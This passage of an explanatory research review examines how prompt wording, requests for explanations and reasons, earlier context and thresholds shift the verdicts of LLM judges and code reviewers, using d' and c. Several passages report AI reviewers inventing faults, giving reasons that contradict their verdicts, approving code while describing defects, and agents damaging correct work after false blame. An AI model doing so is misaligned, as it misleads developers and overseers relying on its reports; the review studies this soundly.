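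Text that set no standard could also make judges stricter. When the researchers added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, 2.5% to 10.5% of the small models' verdicts changed. Of those, 35 changed from safe to unsafe and 8 from unsafe to safe. Some would have changed in a rerun anyway, but chance alone wouldn't explain why so many more changed to unsafe. The judges may have treated an official-looking policy as a stricter one.

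### How much a paraphrase changes

The effect of a harsh instruction needs to be compared with the effect of rewording the prompt without making it harsher. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) has the broadest measurements of the effect of rewording, from tests of 25 judges on 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. In one pair of yes-or-no prompts, the first has the words "factually correct" and the second has "accurate" instead.

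Each judge evaluated every item under two wordings of the prompt, and also evaluated it twice under the same wording to check consistency. The effect of rewording is the agreement between different wordings minus the agreement between identical ones. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on factual statements 100% of the time when the prompt was identical and 95.6% of the time when the wording changed, so rewording lowered agreement by 4.4 percentage points.

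| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judging whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Much of the difference between coherence and the other tasks comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most disagreements on the full scale were between neighbouring scores so, as with the tough evaluator's scores, many of the changes would affect a verdict only if the cutoff fell between those two scores.

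The averages hide large differences between judges. On factual statements, Gemma 4 31B lost 1.2 points and Magistral Small lost 14.0. Larger models weren't consistently more stable in Qwen 3, the only family with three sizes available.

These figures depend on the paraphrases having the same meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one template reversed the meaning of yes and no, which inflated the disagreement. They checked the new templates for reversed answers and mismatched answer options, but no independent reviewer confirmed that each pair asks for the same judgement. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from differences in meaning.

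Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that is wrong under both wordings counts as perfectly stable. It doesn't show which way verdicts change either. If a paraphrase turns 3% of verdicts from approve to reject and another 3% from reject to approve, the approval rate stays the same. But when the safety policy switched from strict to lenient, nearly every change went the same way.

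A judge's consistency can also depend on how it is run. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct requests and inside an agent harness (software that runs a model as an agent), which gave it items in batches of fifty. Using the same prompt to rate coherence, the model agreed with itself 99.8% of the time through direct requests but only 68.4% of the time in the harness. Someone who compared a normal and a harsh prompt once each in that harness could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the wording.

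With the tough prompt that Zhu and colleagues tested, the share of papers scored 8 was 59 points lower than with the prompt without reference papers, so at least 59% of the papers must have received a different score. The largest loss from paraphrasing in *JudgeSense* was 33 points, for a small Llama model rating coherence. The tasks and models differ, but ordinary sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain so large a shift. At a cutoff of 6, approvals differed by only two points between the tough prompt and the one with reference papers, and a paraphrase or a rerun could have produced that difference.

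## What happens when the reviewer must explain faults and propose fixes

Designers often try to make a model reviewer more careful by asking it for a verdict, then its reasons, then a corrected version of anything it rejects. They hope the reviewer will check the work more closely if it has to justify its verdict and fix the faults it reports, even if the prompt isn't harshly worded.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this remedy on more than 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks called HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task came with a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models saw one program at a time and judged whether it met the requirement, without running it. There were three prompts:

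- The direct prompt asked only for a yes or no.
- The explain prompt asked for a yes or no, followed by a short reason.
- The full prompt asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

### More work, more rejections

The table gives the results on HumanEval, which has 164 tasks.

| Model | False approvals, direct | Explain | Full | False rejections, direct | Explain | Full |
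|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

GPT-4o changed the most. Its false rejections rose from 26.2% to 73.2%, while its false approvals fell from 2.44%, or four programs, to zero. On MBPP, the largest benchmark, the full prompt raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. It had approved only 19 buggy programs before, so it made at least 14 extra false rejections for every false approval it avoided.

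On all three benchmarks, all five models rejected more correct programs with the full prompt than with the direct one. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. Mistral became more lenient on HumanEval, where its false approvals rose from 11 to 24 and its false rejections fell from 59 to 51. Gemini made slightly fewer errors of both kinds. Llama was erratic on QuixBugs, which has only 40 tasks. With the full prompt, it approved 30% of the buggy programs and 22.5% of the correct ones.

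The structure of the full prompt may have encouraged rejection. It asks for an explanation and a repair only after a "no", so a model could take those requests as a hint that the program has a fault. The experiment didn't test this separately.

On HumanEval, the full prompt appears to have made Gemini stricter without making it better at telling correct programs from buggy ones. With the direct prompt, Gemini wrongly approved 8.54% of the buggy programs and wrongly rejected 25.6% of the correct ones. With the full prompt, the rates were 5.49% and 34.1%. Jin and Chen don't calculate discernment (d') or the threshold (c), but both follow from these error rates. Discernment is about 2.0 with both prompts, while the threshold rises from about 0.36 to 0.59.

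The counts behind this calculation are small. False approvals fell from 14 to 9, and false rejections rose from 42 to 56. The shift may also be unstable. In a later test of a filter that runs the code, Jin and Chen list full-prompt rates of 7.8% and 25.0%, which differ from their earlier results for the same model and benchmark. The later rates give a c of about 0.37, almost the same as with the direct prompt.

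GPT-4o's shift is much better established, because its false rejection rate in that later test was still 70.7%. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, its d' falls from about 2.6 to 2.1 while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.7. The fall in d' may not be real. If discernment had stayed the same, a threshold this strict would have let through an average of about 0.1 buggy programs out of 164, which is consistent with the zero that Jin and Chen observed.

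An earlier study by the same researchers, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), gave three models only correct programs and found the same direction of change. GPT-4o's approval rate on HumanEval fell from 52.4% with a direct prompt to 11.0% with a full one, compared with a fall from 73.8% to 26.8% in the 2026 study. The direct-prompt rates differ by 21 percentage points for the same model and benchmark, so the exact rates are less reliable than the direction of change.

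### Invented faults and contradictory reasons

When a reviewer rejects a correct program, it has to describe a fault that doesn't exist. Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by the main reason given. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that the task didn't contain. In another 13.2%, it claimed a boundary mistake, such as "less than" where "less than or equal to" belonged, and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the explanations were mostly false claims about what the programs did or had to do.

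Some of these rejections may be defensible, because a short requirement can allow several behaviours and the reference program follows only one. But this ambiguity can't explain the effect of the prompt, because GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct MBPP programs with the direct prompt and 88% of the same programs with the full one.

A model can correctly reject a program but give the wrong explanation. When models rejected buggy programs, their explanations matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The explanations matched the symptom at least 91% of the time, but this test is much easier because "incorrect output" describes many bugs.

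Jin and Chen also used GPT-4o to check whether each written reason supported its verdict. The share of reasons that didn't, or were too unclear to judge, varied widely between models. GPT-4o had 24 such cases with the explain prompt and 39 with the full prompt, out of more than 1,400 verdicts for each. Gemini had 141 on MBPP alone with the explain prompt, about 14% of its verdicts there, though this fell to 97 with the full prompt.

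GPT-4o and Gemini usually contradicted themselves in opposite ways. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 outright contradictions, it rejected a program while arguing that the program was correct. In 88% of Gemini's 147, it approved a program while describing faults in it, so someone who read only its verdicts would miss those warnings. These counts are probably less reliable than the error rates because GPT-4o checked other models' explanations as well as its own.

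### Reasons before the verdict

In both of Jin and Chen's prompts that ask for an explanation, the verdict comes first. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't influence it. The request for an explanation can still affect the verdict, because the model processes the whole prompt before it answers.

*RTLReviewBench*, the benchmark for hardware design code, tested the order of verdict and reason. Its standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. A second version put the reason first and told the model to trace the design's behaviour step by step. With the second version, three models that normally gave short answers became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, rose from 70% to 86%.

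A lower threshold doesn't seem to explain all of this. GPT-4.1's original error rates give a d' of about 1.9, which allows at most about 83% accuracy at the best threshold. Its accuracy was three points higher, which suggests that it also got slightly better at distinguishing buggy code from correct code, although the d' depends on just two missed bugs.

The benchmark then tested the two changes separately on the same three models. Putting the reason before the verdict, without asking for step-by-step tracing, raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Tracing helped only when it came before the verdict; when the verdict came first, asking for tracing tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about a point.

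Putting the reason before the verdict also resolved some contradictions. In 15 answers, a model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and then reached the opposite conclusion. The models got all 15 right when they gave the reason first.

Models that already reason at length before answering changed little, so the results of Jin and Chen may not carry over to them.

Other studies also suggest that giving the reviewer extra work can help. In 2025, Jin and Chen tested two prompts without the repair step. One told the model to list the requirement's demands and check each one. The other told it to describe what the program should do and what it actually does, then compare the two. With the comparison prompt, GPT-4o approved 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 52.4%. However, the checklist prompt lowered its approval rate on MBPP from 63.7% to 48.3%. Since the test included no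 buggy programs, we can't tell whether either prompt made the model more discerning or just more lenient.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests code-review agents on known defects, is a better check because it measures both how many defects an agent finds and how many of its comments are useful. Having the agent reflect on its own review raised both measures for every model, but the best systems still found only about a third of the defects.

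### Newer models and real code changes

Over-rejection persists in some newer models but has almost disappeared in others. *RTLReviewBench* tested 12 models on 114 correct hardware designs and 114 buggy ones, using its standard prompt. In total, the models made 325 false rejections and 59 false approvals. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs and approved 3.5% of the buggy ones. Most of the correct designs come from a public benchmark that may be in the models' training data, so the models could do worse on new code.

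AI reviewers also reject good code in real projects. Lin and colleagues studied 31,073 GitHub comments by CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, that developers had answered. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. In 43.3% of those rejections, or about 24% of all the comments studied, the reported problem didn't exist. Most of the other rejected comments made suggestions that went against the developers' intentions or preferences, or fell outside the purpose of the change.

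Developers replied to only about 9% of the comments collected, and they may be more likely to reply when they disagree. The figures still show that reviewers invent faults outside short benchmark tasks too, but they don't give a false rejection rate, because CodeRabbit's comments aren't verdicts on a whole code change.

Shen, Zhang and Wang's *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026) found the opposite leaning, toward approval. It tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run tests. They approved 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected only 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its effort setting, which controls how much work it does before answering.

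Claude Opus 5.5 approved fewer wrong patches here when it used more effort. It approved 37 of the 55 at low effort and 25 at high effort, and it rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at both levels. Because false rejections didn't rise, the model seems to have become better at telling wrong patches from correct ones rather than more inclined to reject patches in general. However, the labels are disputable for 32 of the wrong patches, because the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Without those 32, the improvement is no longer statistically clear.

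The same doubt affects another result. In 111 of the 290 approvals of wrong patches, the reviewer described the relevant defect and approved the patch anyway. These approvals may have been too lenient, or it may have been reasonable to treat the defects as unimportant. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes AI code-review software.

### Why these reviewers reject too much

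In earlier studies, models that judged code feedback or agents' work mostly approved too much. Differences between models explain part of the contrast, since false rejection rates in *RTLReviewBench* ranged from 1.8% to 58.8% with the same prompt and designs. But the same model can be lenient on one task and strict on another. GPT-4o approved 31% of the failed agent runs in *OSReward* and rejected only 3% of the successful ones. On HumanEval, with the direct prompt, it approved 2% of the buggy programs and rejected 26% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved 3.5% of the buggy hardware designs but at least half of the wrong Django patches.

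The false approval rates were probably low partly because the faults were easy to see. Many of the bugs in Jin and Chen's programs were planted, whereas every patch that Shen and colleagues counted as wrong had passed the benchmark's original tests. On 42 designs in *RTLReviewBench* that appeared with both real and artificial bugs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. However, easy faults don't explain why models reject correct programs.

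The question given to the reviewer also matters. Jin and Chen asked whether the code satisfies the requirement, so any mismatch, real or imagined, was a reason to say no. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. This more lenient standard may account for some of the false approvals.

A written specification gives the reviewer something to compare the code with, but the reviewer may also read extra conditions into it. *RTLReviewBench* found that invented requirements about timing, resets and coding conventions were a common cause of false rejection. The judges of agents' work, by contrast, read each agent's own account of what it had done, which may have made success seem more plausible.

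Missing context can have a similar effect. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges sometimes rejected correct functions because they used code the judge couldn't see, such as parts of Java's standard library. It also found that judges were biased against code written by people, perhaps because model-written code looks more natural to them. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a manual check of 100 false alarms on real code changes attributed 13% to missing knowledge of the project and its conventions.

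None of these studies changed the task, the question and the specification one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### When a stricter prompt is worth its cost

A prompt that raises false rejections can still be a good choice if false approvals are expensive enough. Suppose a false rejection costs $20 of a developer's time and a false approval costs $200 in later repairs. The table applies these costs to batches of 1,000 programs, using the HumanEval error rates from Jin and Chen.

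| Reviewer | Correct programs in the batch | Cost of errors, direct prompt | Cost of errors, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 500 | $11,100 | $8,900 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 900 | $6,300 | $7,200 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | $5,100 | $7,300 |
| GPT-4o | 900 | $5,200 | $13,200 |

With Gemini, the full prompt costs less than the direct prompt when half the programs are bad, but more when only a tenth are. With GPT-4o, it costs more in both batches. Rejecting every program without reading it would cost $10,000 in the half-bad batch, less than using Gemini with the direct prompt.

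With g as the share of correct programs, the stricter prompt is cheaper when:

price of a false approval ÷ price of a false rejection > (g × rise in false rejection rate) ÷ ((1 − g) × fall in false approval rate)

For Gemini, a false approval has to be at least 2.8 times as bad as a false rejection in the half-bad batch, and about 25 times as bad in the other batch. For GPT-4o, the figures are about 19 and 173. Gemini's figures are very rough because they are based on a reduction of only five false approvals.

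A stricter prompt makes the most sense when much of the work is bad and a missed fault would do serious harm, as with a security flaw in a payment system. It makes less sense for routine changes that are mostly sound and go through tests anyway.

False rejections can waste a developer's time, and if an AI agent acts on them, they can also lead it to damage correct work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 models as agents whose correct work was falsely blamed for a problem. The agents couldn't check the claim, and the most easily misled model damaged its correct work in 60% of runs. The accusations came from sources such as colleagues' messages and project files rather than from a model reviewer, but an agent might respond to a reviewer's false rejection in the same way.

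In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including GPT-5.5, would adjust their reviews when the prompt stated the penalty for each kind of error. The models reviewed pairs of patches for the same problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The prompt set the penalty at 10 for a false approval and 1 for a false rejection. It also gave the rule that minimises the expected penalty, which is to reject a patch if its chance of failing is at least 1 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 9%.

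Rejecting every patch would incur a penalty of 1 per pair. All four models did worse, with penalties between 1.4 and 3.7. GPT-5.5 had the highest penalty, which implies that it approved at least 27% of the failing patches despite the warning.

Kudum and colleagues got better results by applying the 9% rule in code to failure estimates that the models had given when the prompt weighted both errors equally. The penalty for errors fell to between 1.0 and 1.1 per pair, which was still no better than rejecting every patch. The rule approved at most 2.25% of the patches.

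## Why a stricter prompt may not make a better reviewer

Four claims make up the case against relying on stricter wording:

- Wording moves a reviewer's threshold more than its discernment.
- Some models hardly respond to wording, or respond in only one direction.
- Parts of the context that nobody meant as instructions also move the verdict.
- No threshold helps much if the reviewer can barely tell good work from bad.

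Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Wording moves the threshold more than discernment

An instruction to be harsh gives the model no information about the work under review. If nothing else changes, the model judges the same evidence against a higher threshold for approval. It can get better at telling good work from bad only if the instruction also changes what it does, for example by making it check steps it would otherwise have skipped.

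Earlier results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash for explanations and fixes raised its threshold but not its d', and the tough-evaluator prompt mostly lowered scores of 8 to 6.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, used a larger set of 929 correct and 929 faulty step-by-step solutions to maths problems from ProcessBench, a public benchmark with human labels. The reviewer had to say whether a solution was correct and, if not, name the first wrong step. The main study used three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Qwen-27B and Qwen-35B from here on) and Mistral's Ministral-3-14B. Each model reviewed the solutions under five wordings of the same request.

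Before the main experiment, a test measured how much a prompt could raise each model's false rejection rate. Qwen-35B otherwise rejected about 23% of the correct solutions, and a prompt written to be as strict as possible raised that rate by 12.28 percentage points. But a plain restatement of the task, with no demand for strictness, raised it by 6.78 points, so more than half of the increase may have had nothing to do with strictness.

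The check measured only false rejections, so it can't show whether the strict prompt also helped the model catch more mistakes. Signal detection theory can estimate how many more the model would catch just by rejecting more readily. Under the normal prompt, Qwen-35B caught 90.1% of the faulty solutions, which gives a d' (a measure of how well it tells faulty solutions from correct ones) of about 2.0. If d' stayed the same and false rejections rose by 12.28 points, the model would catch about 95%. In a batch of 1,000 solutions, half of them faulty, it would catch about 25 more faulty solutions and reject about 61 more correct ones. Only a catch rate clearly above 95% would be evidence that the strict prompt had made the model better at telling the two apart.

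Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested some wording changes on both correct and faulty solutions. Each change added a sentence about what would happen after the review, for example that the same model would have to repair the solution. On the two Qwen models, d' changed significantly in 13 comparisons after correction for multiple comparisons, and it fell in all 13. On Ministral, the only significant change in d' was an increase.

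So the claim is too strong if it means that wording can't affect discernment at all. One sentence about a future repair changed discernment, though mostly for the worse. This may partly explain why review prompts that ask for a fix do badly, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri only told the model about a later repair and didn't ask for one in the same answer.

### Some models hardly respond to wording

Three of the five models passed the preliminary check. A model passed if its false rejection rate moved by more than its normal noise under at least one of three prompts: the plain restatement, the push for strictness and the push for leniency. The rates for the other two models, Google's Gemma-4-26B and Gemma-4-31B, stayed within normal noise under all three.

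Telling the models to be lenient had very different effects on the three that passed. It lowered false rejections by 13.93 points on Ministral and 4.07 points on Qwen-27B. On Qwen-35B the estimated drop was 1.76 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero, so the instruction may not have made that model any more lenient, even though it became much stricter when told to be strict.

A strict prompt tuned on one model may not work on another. On the Gemma models, a harsh instruction might have no visible effect on the verdicts. On Qwen-35B, it could easily make the reviewer too strict, and softening the wording would not easily undo that. These results come only from correct solutions, so a model could still catch more or fewer mistakes under a stricter prompt even if its false rejection rate stayed the same.

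Some prompt details that a designer might expect to matter had no apparent effect. Telling the reviewer that it, rather than another model, would repair the solution showed no effect in any of the 15 combinations of model and wording, and the estimates were all below 0.4 points. Khullar and colleagues similarly found that simply telling a model it had written the work barely changed its ratings.

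Other wording also affected the reviews. Qwen-27B's false rejections rose consistently, by 2.8 to 3.2 points, when it was told that it would repair the solution only if it found an error, rather than in every case. If the model had been avoiding extra work, it would have reported fewer errors.

A model that doesn't respond to the prompt's wording can still be a good reviewer. If its approval threshold is already about right, a stray phrase won't move it, which is useful. But if the threshold is too strict or too lenient, the designer has to correct it by some means other than the prompt.

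### Context that nobody meant as an instruction

The main experiment used exactly the same review request each time and changed only the conversation before it. In one condition, that conversation contained a finished exchange in which the model had audited a different solution and then been asked to repair it. In the comparison condition, it contained an equally long exchange about a task unrelated to reviewing.

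The earlier audit and repair lowered false rejections in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. The unrelated exchange had no clear effect on two of the models and slightly raised false rejections on the third, Qwen-27B. The reduction therefore depended on what the earlier conversation contained.

The next table compares reviews with no earlier conversation to reviews that followed the model's own audit and repair, both using the study's main wording. The d' and c values are calculated from the reported rates. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards rejection.

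| Model | Earlier audit and repair | Rejected, correct solutions | Rejected, faulty solutions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-27B | No | 18.5% | 90.8% | 2.22 | +0.22 |
| Qwen-27B | Yes | 15.7% | 90.5% | 2.32 | +0.15 |
| Qwen-35B | No | 23.2% | 90.1% | 2.02 | +0.28 |
| Qwen-35B | Yes | 19.7% | 88.5% | 2.05 | +0.17 |
| Ministral | No | 69.1% | 96.9% | 1.37 | +1.18 |
| Ministral | Yes | 62.6% | 95.7% | 1.39 | +1.02 |

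Across the wordings, the threshold (c) moved towards approval in all 15 combinations, and the shift remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons in 13. No change in discernment (d') remained significant, but the test for it was only half as sensitive, because the formulas make the estimate of d' twice as uncertain as that of c. The estimated change in d' was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, so a small gain in discernment is quite possible. On Qwen-27B, the estimated gain in the table is larger than the shift in the threshold.

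The result was clearer in a smaller test that let the Qwen models reason at length before answering. The threshold again moved towards approval on both models, while the estimated change in d' was almost exactly zero. This test used only one of the five wordings.

The shift towards leniency helped in the main experiment because these reviewers were rejecting too much. In a hand check of 50 false rejections by Ministral, 41 were wrong, eight were defensible strict readings and one pointed to a probable error in the answer key. In one of the wrong ones, the model's output described a step as correct and then criticized how it handled the units. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, though the rise remained significant after correction in only six. If a reviewer already approved too much, the same shift would let more bad work through.

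It isn't clear how the earlier exchange has this effect. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite evidence that a model's judgements drift towards the tone of the preceding conversation. If so, a model should reject more solutions after an audit that found an error. On Ministral, an earlier audit of a faulty solution instead lowered false rejections by 4 to 6 points more than the ordinary kind did, under all five wordings. On the Qwen models, the content of the repair seemed to matter more than the earlier verdict. The researchers therefore don't propose a single mechanism.

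The result may not generalise far. It comes from one maths benchmark and open-weight models, none of them a frontier commercial model, and it holds for models that a preliminary check had shown to respond to wording. Gemma-4-31B failed that check, and an earlier audit and repair raised its false rejections by 1.58 points.

Context can also make reviewers stricter. In the restaurant audits by Chen and colleagues, detailed accounts of the assistant's supposed checks raised false rejections on average, but the change differed greatly between models. The table shows false rejection rates for the three models that changed most, with and without labels saying which restaurant each review excerpt described. The detailed account in the table is the longest version, in which the assistant also claims to have double-checked a particular requirement.

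| Reviewer | No account, no labels | Detailed account, no labels | No account, labels | Detailed account, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The rates for the other two reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without labels, they rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and those increases could be due to chance.

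Length alone doesn't seem to explain the shift. The longest account was no worse than the next longest, and for Qwen3-Next-80B it was slightly better (96% against 98%). Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to claims that the work had been checked, which give a suspicious reviewer more statements to verify. The accounts made reviewers more suspicious here, contrary to the common worry that a confident account of the work will fool a reviewer into approving it.

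Such accounts could still reduce reviewers' discernment. The evidence that exposed each error was always visible, and the reviewers caught nearly all the flawed recommendations in every condition, so a reduction would have been hard to detect. The result could be different for well-hidden errors. The study also used only 19 tasks, all about restaurants.

Lopsided worked examples can also move the threshold unintentionally, as the tests on answers to video questions showed. Temperature, a setting outside the prompt that controls how random a model's output is, may matter too. Cacioli varied it while small models answered trivia questions. Raising it shifted the threshold and increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, although the models got fewer questions right. The probabilities they assigned to right and wrong answers had spread further apart, but the models had gained no knowledge. Since the temperature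 also changed the answers themselves, the result may not apply to a reviewer judging fixed work.

These results make it risky to set a reviewer's threshold through prompt wording and assume it will stay there. A team might tune a prompt on single items in fresh conversations, then use the reviewer in a system where its context includes agents' work logs or its own past repairs. On Qwen-35B, the earlier audit and repair lowered false rejections by 3.59 points, about twice the estimated effect of an outright push for leniency. On Ministral, the push for leniency had the larger effect, so context doesn't always outweigh instructions.

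### When the reviewer can barely tell good work from bad

A threshold can separate good work from bad only if the reviewer already ranks the work in roughly the right order. If good and bad work seem equally good to the reviewer, a stricter threshold rejects the same share of both.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a kind of review where models come close to this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident of both scores and rated one proposal at least two points higher out of five. The model must pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

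The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing would average 50%, but could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60% on 92 pairs. The other 18 models all scored within that range.

A choice between two items doesn't involve a threshold for approval, so accuracy on pairs measures discernment directly. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, 60% accuracy corresponds to a d' of about 0.36 and 77% to about 1.04. The table shows what hypothetical lax and strict thresholds would do at each d', for a batch in which half the proposals are good.

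| Accuracy on pairs | Lax: bad work approved | Lax: good work approved | Lax: approvals that are good | Strict: bad work approved | Strict: good work approved | Strict: approvals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 85% | 53% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 77% | 75% | 96% | 56% | 10% | 41% | 80% |

At 50%, strictness only reduces the number of approvals. At 60%, it raises the share of approved proposals that are good from 53% to 64%, but the reviewer then rejects 82% of the good ones. So a stricter threshold can help a reviewer whose discernment is slightly above chance. It might suit a funder who can support only a few of hundreds of proposals, but not someone who needs most of the good ones approved.

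The labels on these pairs are uncertain. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, the researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web, which may be too little for either to form a considered opinion. The labels also record researchers' preferences and don't measure which project would have succeeded.

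Models do much better on a task that measures research judgement by results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate, fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation for its experiments as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score (2.3 times the efficiency, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37). The model sees the result of each experiment before it plans the next one, whereas a reviewer of proposals has to judge ideas nobody has tried. Near-chance results on *TASTE* therefore aren't evidence that models lack research judgement in general.

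A reviewer can also have reasonable discernment overall and still miss particular kinds of fault. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to grade whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Some edits changed only the format, style or word order. Others made the claim broader, for example by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins, or more confident, for example by deleting a "may". Three people independently decided which edits changed how much the sentence claimed.

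On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that mattered, while Llama 4 Scout did so on 9.3%. The judges changed their verdicts on 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" becoming "all", but on only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge.

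These judges changed their verdicts nearly six times as often for relevant edits as for irrelevant ones, which is well above chance. But their blind spots limit how much a stricter prompt can help. If a judge gives a careful claim and its exaggerated version the same score, any cutoff will pass both or reject both.

The researchers chose cutoffs at which each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. With a lower requirement, the judges might have detected more of the important changes but also reacted to more trivial ones. Some judges may also have detected changes that their scores were too coarse to show. The study included no frontier models and didn't test whether a harsh prompt would make the judges detect more changes.

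### When a different prompt does help

A stricter prompt should help a reviewer that has good discernment but a lax threshold. In the recordings of AI agents that Sun and colleagues collected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 97.5% of the successful runs and 19.7% of the failed ones, a d' of about 2.8. If a prompt moved the model's threshold to the midpoint without changing d', the model would approve about 92% of the successful runs and 8% of the failed ones. Its accuracy would rise from about 88% to 92%, above the 89.7% of the study's most accurate judge. This gain wouldn't require better discernment, but nobody has shown that a particular wording would move the threshold by exactly this much.

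Mazaheri and Mazaheri found the reverse case, in which overly strict reviewers improved by becoming more lenient. In both cases, a designer needs examples of known good and bad work to tell whether the threshold is too strict or too lenient.

Clearer instructions and evidence can also give the reviewer information it lacked, as the labels did in the restaurant audits. In about 60% of the false rejections made without labels, the reviewer said it could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. This complaint disappeared when labels were added. With the most detailed account, labels lowered the false rejection rate by 21 to 32 percentage points on the three models that changed most, and the reviewers still caught every flawed recommendation.

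Better discernment would produce fewer false rejections with no extra misses. But the reviewers caught every error with or without the labels, so a shift in their threshold could have produced the same rates. The labels did add information, because without them nothing in the prompt connected the excerpts to the restaurants.

The rubric test in *TASTE* offers more direct evidence, because the models chose between two proposals, and an approval threshold can't affect that choice. Baig and colleagues tested five models with and without the rubric that the human researchers had used. Accuracy rose for all five, from 46% to 60% for Fable 5 and from 40% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.8, but by only one to five points for the other three. The samples are small, so part of the improvement could be luck. Still, the rubric described what the researchers were looking for, which an instruction to be harsh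 would not have done.

The rubric told readers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but this instruction didn't work. When both proposals in a pair came from the same question, the models' written reasons suggested that the question had decided the choice 42% of the time. Deleting the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so this amounts to about three more correct choices, but it suggests that removing a distraction can help even when telling models to ignore it doesn't.

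Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to a prompt that already contained the rubric helped GPT-5.6 Sol and hurt Claude Opus 5. Baig and colleagues read the models' reasons and found that the models often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

Prompts that change how the reviewer works can also help. In the tests on hardware designs, asking for the reason before the verdict helped, even though that prompt was no harsher than the original. Wording can be expected to improve a model's ability to tell good work from bad only by changing what the model does before it commits to a verdict.

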